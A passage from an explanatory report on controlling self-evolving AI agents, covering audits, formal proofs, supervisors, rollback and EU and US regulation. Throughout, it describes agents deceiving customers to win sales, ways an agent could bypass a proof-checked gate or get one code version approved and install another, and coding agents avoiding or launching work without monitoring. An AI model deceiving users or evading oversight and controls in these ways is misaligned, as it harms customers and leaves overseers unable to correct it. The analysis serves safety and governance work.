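EVOLVE therefore has a model audit each tool for the same ten flaws and repair it if necessary. The system discards any tool that still fails after three rounds. Without knowing the model's verdicts, security researchers inspected 360 tools from before the audit and 360 from after the repairs. They found flaws in 86 of the first group (24%) and 26 of the second (7%).

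The auditing model had missed 6 of those 26 and flagged 25 of the repaired tools, some of them wrongly. If EVOLVE discards everything the auditor flags, 6 flawed tools would remain among 335, or about 2%. That is a large improvement, but the auditor is the same underlying model that writes the tools, with different instructions, so it may also miss weaknesses in the audit that it doesn't recognise when writing a tool.

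The audit also mainly checks for coding flaws, and a well-written tool can still block the wrong actions. One published example of a tool flags any action that copies a file to a "temporary folder", which ordinary programs routinely do. In a test on 252 cases, EVOLVE's tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's safety judgements from 62.7% to 78.2%. The other published rates imply that GPT-4o alone wrongly flagged 91 of the 97 safe cases, and still flagged 53 with the tools. These results may be optimistic, because EVOLVE built the tools while working through the same 252 cases.

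### What a proof covers

The SEVerA framework applies verified synthesis to self-evolving agents. This method replaces the auditor's opinion with a mathematical proof. The designers write a requirement in formal logic, and a program becomes part of the agent only if a proof checker confirms that it meets the requirement for every permitted input.

Developers can prove properties of a program that checks a language model's output, even though nobody can prove much about what the model will write. Suppose the junior bidder has to put its delivery time in a separate field, and this number must never be lower than the one in the developer's schedule. After the model drafts a bid, the program compares the two numbers. If the bid promises 14 days and the schedule has 21, the program replaces the 14 with 21.

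A proof about this program holds no matter how the model changes. Even if the agent retrains its weights or rewrites its sales advice, the number in that field will never be too low. Testing can't guarantee this, because 300 clean results in a row are still consistent with a violation rate of about 1%.

But the proof covers only the stated requirement:

- The bidder could write "you will be ready for the holiday season" in the free text, which implies a date without using the field.
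- It could invent a reference from an earlier client, because the requirement doesn't mention references.
- If the developer's schedule is wrong, the program will faithfully enforce a false date.
- The proof assumes that the agent always sends its bids through the program. An agent with direct access to email could bypass it.

Formal proofs therefore suit limits on payments, file access and other actions that a program can check exactly. Honesty in ordinary language is much harder to specify, and a requirement that captured only part of it would have the same weakness as an incomplete score.

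### Controls outside the agent's reach

A gate or a proof checker is useful only if the agent can't rewrite it. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that may change its own instructions, tools and program code, while a separate program starts, supervises and stops it. When the owner sends the stop command, this supervisor reads it before the agent does and ends every process. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and none of the agent's ordinary tools can raise it. The owner can restore an earlier version of the agent or replace it.

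Before Ouroboros accepts a change to the agent's own code, it runs automatic checks, takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed code and has several models review it. It then takes the fingerprint again and abandons the update if the code changed during the review, so the agent can't get approval for one version and install another. The reviewers judge each change against a standing document of principles, which the agent can't delete or replace as a whole.

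The longest public trial is of an agent called Hope. By 6 August 2026, it had run for 161 days, dealt with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 changes to its own code. Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of attempted changes, but that rate doesn't show how many of the rejected changes were harmful or how many of the accepted ones were safe. Razzhigaev and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent.

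The trial had no recorded case of Hope resisting a shutdown. In one incident, the deletion of nearly all unsaved work triggered the agent's own rescue mechanism before the operator could reset it. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to protect itself, but the incident shows why the supervisor should hold the power to halt. Otherwise, a useful rescue mechanism could develop into one that interferes with a shutdown. The trial followed only one agent, so it provides limited evidence about how well the controls would work in others.

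The choice of model also needs protection. An agent that can switch to another company's model may lose its refusals without changing its safety rules, and an anchored safety circuit would not help once the agent stopped using the network that contains it. Ouroboros therefore treats switching models as a configuration change that people can audit.

The boundary around an agent may have gaps. Some earlier test runs could write files to the operator's real desktop because they had inherited access to the home folder. Razzhigaev and colleagues closed this gap but concede that complete isolation would require a stronger sandbox.

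### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier version repairs the agent but doesn't undo its past actions. If the junior bidder has promised 20 clients a shop in 14 days, those clients will still expect their shops. Payments and emails have gone out, and other agents may have copied a harmful skill. Chen and colleagues point out that a single successful path proves that an attack works, but recovery has to deal with every place where the harmful influence could become active again.

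More frequent testing limits the damage but does not eliminate it. Suppose testers check the bidder after every 50 jobs and always recognise drift. If drift is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, the bidder will complete an average of about 25 jobs after it starts drifting and before the testers notice.

A rollback also restores the earlier version's faults. In Ouroboros, a rollback needs no new review because reviewers already approved the earlier version. But they may have approved it before anyone discovered a flaw that a later change fixed.

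Rollback leaves the evolution function and the market unchanged. The honest version of the bidder will lose to the same rival and receive the same feedback, so it may well rewrite its pitch in the same way. Unless the developers also change the feedback or add a gate, they will probably have to roll it back again.

Limits on outside effects therefore need to apply before the agent acts. Shao and colleagues recommend human approval for high-stakes operations. A spending cap also helps, since an agent that can spend only $100 a day can't lose $10,000 overnight. But a cap doesn't prevent the agent from sending a false promise, which costs nothing.

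### What constraints cost in competition

These limits may put a careful developer at a disadvantage. If constrained agents lose to unconstrained ones, the market will favor the unconstrained agents, however well the constraints work.

Some safeguards reduced measured performance very little. The anchor lowered the capability score by 0.14 points in one of Liu and colleagues' tests and 0.45 in the other. SE-Agent fixed 46% of 50 software bugs before evolution and 60% afterward, both with and without the warning about its memories, although a test of 50 bugs could easily miss a small loss from the warning.

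Other constraints have greater drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that a reward model that penalised unsafe answers reduced capability gains and only partly protected safety. In the 252-case test, EVOLVE's tools required an average of 3.24 language-model calls per case instead of one. If reviewers block 63.5% of changes, an agent like Hope needs about 2.7 attempts for each change they accept. Ouroboros scored very well on several benchmarks, but these tests used frozen copies, so they can't show how much the controls slow its development.

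Forbidding all change would usually reduce an agent's performance much more than limiting it. SE-Agent's success rate on software bugs would fall by 14 percentage points. The computer-operating agent SEAgent would complete 13.0% of tasks in a code editor instead of 40.5%.

Even a one-time capability loss of 1% can matter if its effect on market share compounds. Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal market shares, and each share grows every round in proportion to the agent's capability score. With the scores from the longer anchoring test, the anchored agents would fall from half of the market to a third after about 70 rounds. Real markets don't follow benchmark scores this closely.

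These tests also leave out what may be the largest drawback, which is that an agent held to a norm can lose to agents that break it. Breaking a norm doesn't help an agent solve mathematics problems, so the anchor doesn't hold it back there. But a gate that stops a bidder from lying removes its winning move. In the earlier bidding example with a 10% detection rate, deception earns 0.44 and honesty 0.40. On the same assumptions, honest bidders would fall from half of the market to a third in about seven rounds. A faster or more accurate gate wouldn't help, because the loss comes from obeying the norm.

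The best reply is that the environment can change. At a detection rate of 15%, deception earns only 0.36, so the constrained agent does better. Deposits that clients can claim have a similar effect, and legal duties on every competitor would remove much of the advantage of being unconstrained.

A constraint can also be a selling point if clients can verify it. The client in the Bidding Arena could not check delivery dates. If one bidder could prove that its dates always match the developer's schedule, a sensible client would have reason to prefer it, even over a rival that promised to finish sooner. None of these studies tested whether clients would prefer such a bidder.

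### Control and useful novelty

Constraints may also prevent useful improvements, because designers write rules for the changes they expect, and the most valuable changes may be ones they didn't expect. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), whom Shao and colleagues cite, described a tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI, which keeps producing new things without a fixed end point.

For example, the junior bidder might win the job honestly by offering to deliver the shop in stages. A gate that allowed only changes in tone would block that offer as well as the false promise.

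One reply is to let the agent explore freely but restrict what it can put into use. Hope chooses its own projects and faces review only when it proposes a change to its code. This left room for useful ideas. For instance, after people complained about duplicate messages, Hope found the cause and added a check that prevents them. Anchoring similarly leaves more than 98% of the network's features free to change.

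Free exploration is harder when the agent can learn only from real people. A bidding agent can't find out in a sandbox whether clients will accept staged delivery, because simulated clients may respond differently. Developers could let the agent try the new offer with a few clients and require it to let those clients cancel. This would slow the agent down but limit the harm from bad ideas while still allowing good ones.

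A gate can also allow more novelty if it has better information. The staged offer and the false promise both advertise a shop in 14 days, so a gate that checks only the pitch may not distinguish them. If it also has access to the developer's real schedule, it can approve the staged offer and reject the false promise.

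## Rules and responsibility for agents that change after release

Safety approval usually covers one version of a product. A company shows that one design of a lift or a heart monitor is safe, and seeks approval again if it changes the design. A self-evolving agent makes new versions while people are using it. Hope, the agent in the Ouroboros trial, changed its own code almost seven times a day. If reviewers needed 90 days to assess one version, Hope would have made about 600 more changes before they finished. An automatic gate can keep up with that pace, but someone must be required to install it and held responsible for what it misses.

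### Who answers for a dishonest sales agent

In a hypothetical case, a software company builds a self-evolving sales agent on another firm's language model. A furniture shop that sells in Europe and the United States uses the agent to answer customers online. The shop tests it for a month and finds it honest. In the sixth week, the agent tells a customer that a sofa will arrive before Christmas without checking the stock, and the customer buys it. The agent saves the lesson that firm delivery dates close sales. Two months later, it gives a false date in 5% of its 1,000 weekly conversations, misleading 50 customers a week.

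The problem first becomes visible when a sofa arrives late. If delivery takes four weeks and the shop reviews its complaints every four weeks, the agent will mislead 200 to 400 customers at this rate before anyone can see a pattern. The shop has the complaints, while the software company has the agent's memory and earlier versions, so neither can easily connect the late sofas with the lesson from week six.

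The shop probably doesn't have to report the late sofa to anyone. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for certain systems, and the incident must involve something like a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

The shop can switch the agent off, and a court or consumer authority can order the shop to stop misleading customers. Perhaps only the software company can restore an honest version, and whether it must do so depends on its contract with the shop.

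The shop will usually have to pay, because the agent made the promise in its name. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a traveller wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the traveller about C$650 in damages. The furniture shop could try to recover its costs from the software company, but that again depends on their contract.

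### How the EU AI Act treats change

The AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The furniture agent isn't high-risk, but an agent that assessed customers' health and set the price of their insurance would be.

Under the EU AI Act, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the "provider", must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for things such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

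Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The documentation must describe the changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

Suppose the insurance agent's provider documents that the agent will adjust the order of its questions and the wording of its explanations. The agent can then do both without a new assessment. If the provider wrote only that "the agent will rewrite its instructions to increase sales", the plan would cover almost any change, including one that makes the agent lie, so it seems too vague. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail a plan needs.

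After an unplanned change, the provider has to test the new version to find out whether the change has affected compliance. It must therefore do much of the work of an assessment just to learn whether it needs one, and an agent like Hope would require this several times a day.

The Act also requires providers of learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. This comes close to describing drift through memory, where an agent wins a sale with a false promise and the record of that sale influences its next promise. However, a provider might argue that an agent that lies equally to everyone isn't biased.

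After a sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. One reason for this duty, according to a recital of the Act, is that some systems continue to learn. Under the same recital, monitoring should also cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which could include the rivals whose offers determine what succeeds. If the monitoring plan is loosely written, a provider could still satisfy it by tracking sales and error rates without measuring honesty.

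It's also unclear who has modified an agent that modifies itself. A business that uses a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes its provider under the Act. If the agent made the change while the business was running it, both the business and the original provider could say they didn't make it. Responsibility should probably fall on whoever controls the evolution function, since that party can limit which changes the agent keeps.

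### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the definition of substantial modification, the exception for planned changes and the duty on feedback loops as they were. It postponed most of the rules that would give them effect:

| Duty | Start |
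|---|---|
| Not using certain manipulative or deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Accuracy, records, human oversight and control of feedback loops in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| New assessments, monitoring after sale and incident reports for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, the two later dates in practice |

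The duties in the last row apply only to high-risk systems. The Omnibus didn't formally postpone the duties, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027.

The furniture shop's customers must therefore already be told that they are talking to an AI system. The ban on deceptive techniques may not protect them, because it covers only techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which a late sofa seldom does. Nobody told the agent to lie, but Ying and colleagues' bidding agents often wrote in their reasoning that they would deceive. It's an open question whether such reasoning would make the deception purposeful.

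A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's new rules start is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A provider could release an agent in November 2027 and let it rewrite itself for years. If the agent's own rewrites count as design changes, it will soon lose the exemption. If "design" means only what the provider built, including the evolution function, the agent could remain exempt even if its behaviour changed completely. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

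The European Union also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring after sale. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to settle how providers should monitor an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

### Change plans for medical devices

American regulators have more experience with approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan should contain:

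- a description of each planned change, including whether the device will change automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against fixed criteria and delivering the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination.

Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of unseen scans. If the retrained program finds only 93%, the manufacturer keeps the old version. The device must also keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use this plan to turn it into a program that looks for tumours.

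This works because the task is narrow, doctors can establish the right answers, and the manufacturer knows roughly what it wants to change. The designers of an open-ended agent can't list its most useful changes in advance.

A plan could instead list what has to stay the same. The furniture agent's plan might let it change its wording, questions and product suggestions freely, but require it to take delivery dates from the warehouse's records. Every new version would have to pass new honesty tests, and the software company would restore an earlier version if complaints rose above a set rate. A regulator would then approve these requirements rather than each change.

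This would slow the agent's evolution. Each version would need 760 fresh cases, as calculated earlier, so an agent that changed as often as Hope would need over 5,000 a day. The company would do better to collect the agent's changes and release one tested version a week. This plan could suit an agent that sells furniture, but a general assistant that handles a user's email, money and health records has too many duties for the list to be complete.

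### State laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

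The law also requires them to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send the state regular summaries. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes a study in which researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI found no publicly named person or team responsible for either task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the California law and the AI Act, covers internal use only where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

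New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Neither law generally covers firms that deploy agents. The furniture shop trained no model, and the software company only built an agent around one. The harm is also too small. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If each misled customer lost $40, the furniture agent would take more than 9,000 years to cause $1 billion in damage. California counts deception as a critical incident only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so deceiving customers doesn't qualify.

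These limits make sense for laws about catastrophes, but they leave a gap for self-evolving agents. If an agent's behavior drifts because its memory or instructions change, the developer has no modified model to report.

### Safety cases for agent workloads

OpenAI has introduced a company rule that fits changing agents better in one respect. The rule relies on safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the furniture agent, the main claim of a safety case might be that the agent gives a false date in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The evidence would include test results, the check against the warehouse's records, and a reason to believe that this check can't fail unnoticed.

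Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to automatically end any workload that fell short. The plan followed several cases in which OpenAI's agents launched work without the required monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the wider process, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Reviewers judge the model together with its safeguards. During research, when they know least about a model's behaviour, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

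A safety case for a category of work stays in force when the agent's version changes, which is an advantage over approving each version. But a change to the agent can undermine the case. For example, OpenAI's monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions, so a case that relies on written intentions would fail if the agent evolved to stop writing them. The case should therefore name the facts it depends on and lapse when one of them is no longer true.

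Monitors can also become outdated. Help Net Security reports that when a developer introduces a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them. A self-evolving agent could cause the same problem each time it rewrites itself.

The rule's main weakness is that OpenAI judges its own arguments. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is an outside regulator. The rule also wouldn't cover a shop's agent that runs on an OpenAI model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an earlier proposal, similarly left out companies that build products on frontier systems. Common standards might eventually help with the problem of OpenAI judging its own arguments. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and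 Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

### Rules that make lying less profitable

The rules so far mostly tell companies what to check. Lawmakers could also change what the agent's environment rewards, for example by requiring a shop to refund 20% of the price automatically whenever a delivery misses the date its agent gave. A false date would then bring a quick and certain financial penalty, much like the deposits that reduced cheating in Lei and colleagues' market. This works for claims someone can verify, such as dates, prices and references, but does little about an agent that tells every customer the most expensive sofa suits them best.

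Ordinary liability depends on customers making claims. Suppose a false date earns the shop $15 in extra profit on average and costs the customer $40. If all misled customers claimed their loss, the shop would lose $25 per lie. If only 10% claimed, it would pay an average of $4 and gain $11. Lying stops being profitable only when more than 37.5% of customers claim. This threshold works like the detection rate at which honesty becomes more profitable than lying. With 10% claiming, each successful claim would have to cost the shop more than $150, nearly four times the customer's loss. Fines and collective lawsuits can make up the difference.

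The agent never pays damages, and a judgment may come years after its memory recorded the sale as a success. Liability can therefore prevent drift only by giving people a reason to add honesty to the feedback or install a gate. Sharing liability between the shop and the software company would give both a reason to act. The software company has little reason to repair an evolution function that it alone controls if only the shop is liable, and the shop has little reason to read the complaints it receives if only the software company is liable.

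The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, partly address harm from agents that change after release. They cover software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. But the rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer who has only lost money needs another basis for a claim.

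Disclosing changes could also help, but few people would read several notices a day about new wording. Notices would be more useful if companies sent them only when an agent gained a new power, such as granting refunds, or began to learn from a different kind of feedback. Companies should also keep every earlier version of an agent so that investigators can find out when it began to lie.

Incident reports would help most if they included small failures, because one shop's late sofa deliveries may be part of a pattern that only the software company can see. Companies may not want to publish such details. Researchers from Oxford and SaferAI suggest publishing summary figures and giving the complete data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

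An auditor who examined one version of Hope a year would see one of about 2,460 versions. A better audit would test the evolution function itself and inspect the gate and a sample of real conversations. Auditors would also need to form their own view of each change, because Help Net Security notes that people who review an agent's code tend to accept the explanation the agent sends with it.

An article in the National Law Review proposes that companies require documented human approval before a model may modify itself, and that they make a named senior person accountable for each highly autonomous system. The idea comes from financial regulation, where brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. The named person would need the authority to pause the agent and enough knowledge to recognise when to do so. This would fill the gap in the furniture case, where nobody was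 responsible for noticing the problem. Approving every change is less realistic, because at seven changes a day, approval would soon become a formality. People could approve new tools, new permissions and changes to the evolution function, while an automatic gate checks changes to the wording of sales advice.

### Whether consumer and contract law is enough

New rules may seem unnecessary for a shop that misleads its customers, since that is already illegal. EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices, and US federal law prohibits deceptive ones. Neither generally requires proof of intent to deceive. The prohibitions apply to every version of the agent, so they don't become outdated when it changes. The shop can use its contract with the software company to demand tests, records and compensation, and an insurer might require the same. Existing law also lets companies find the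 cheapest way of staying honest, whereas a detailed rule about memory or retraining could be obsolete within a year.

The objections are mainly about evidence and scale. A customer who has lost $40 will rarely sue, and one who does may find that the version of the agent that misled them no longer exists. Business clients, such as the clothing brand in the bidding example, often have to rely on their contract and the general law of misrepresentation, and the contract may limit what they can claim.

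One evolution function may also serve many shops. Suppose 1,000 shops use the furniture agent, and each receives one extra complaint a week about a late delivery. No shop would notice anything unusual. The software company would see the 1,000 extra complaints only if the shops passed them on. A court deciding a single dispute about a sofa is unlikely to discover this pattern.

Existing law seems adequate on what is forbidden and who should compensate the customer, but it is much weaker on who has to look for the problem and preserve the evidence. Three narrow duties would fill most of that gap. Companies would have to keep old versions and conversation records for a set period, pass complaints to whoever controls the evolution function, and name someone who can stop the agent. These duties could apply only to agents that change after release. A small shop that found them too expensive could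 switch off its agent's learning, which might make little difference if the agent only sells sofas.
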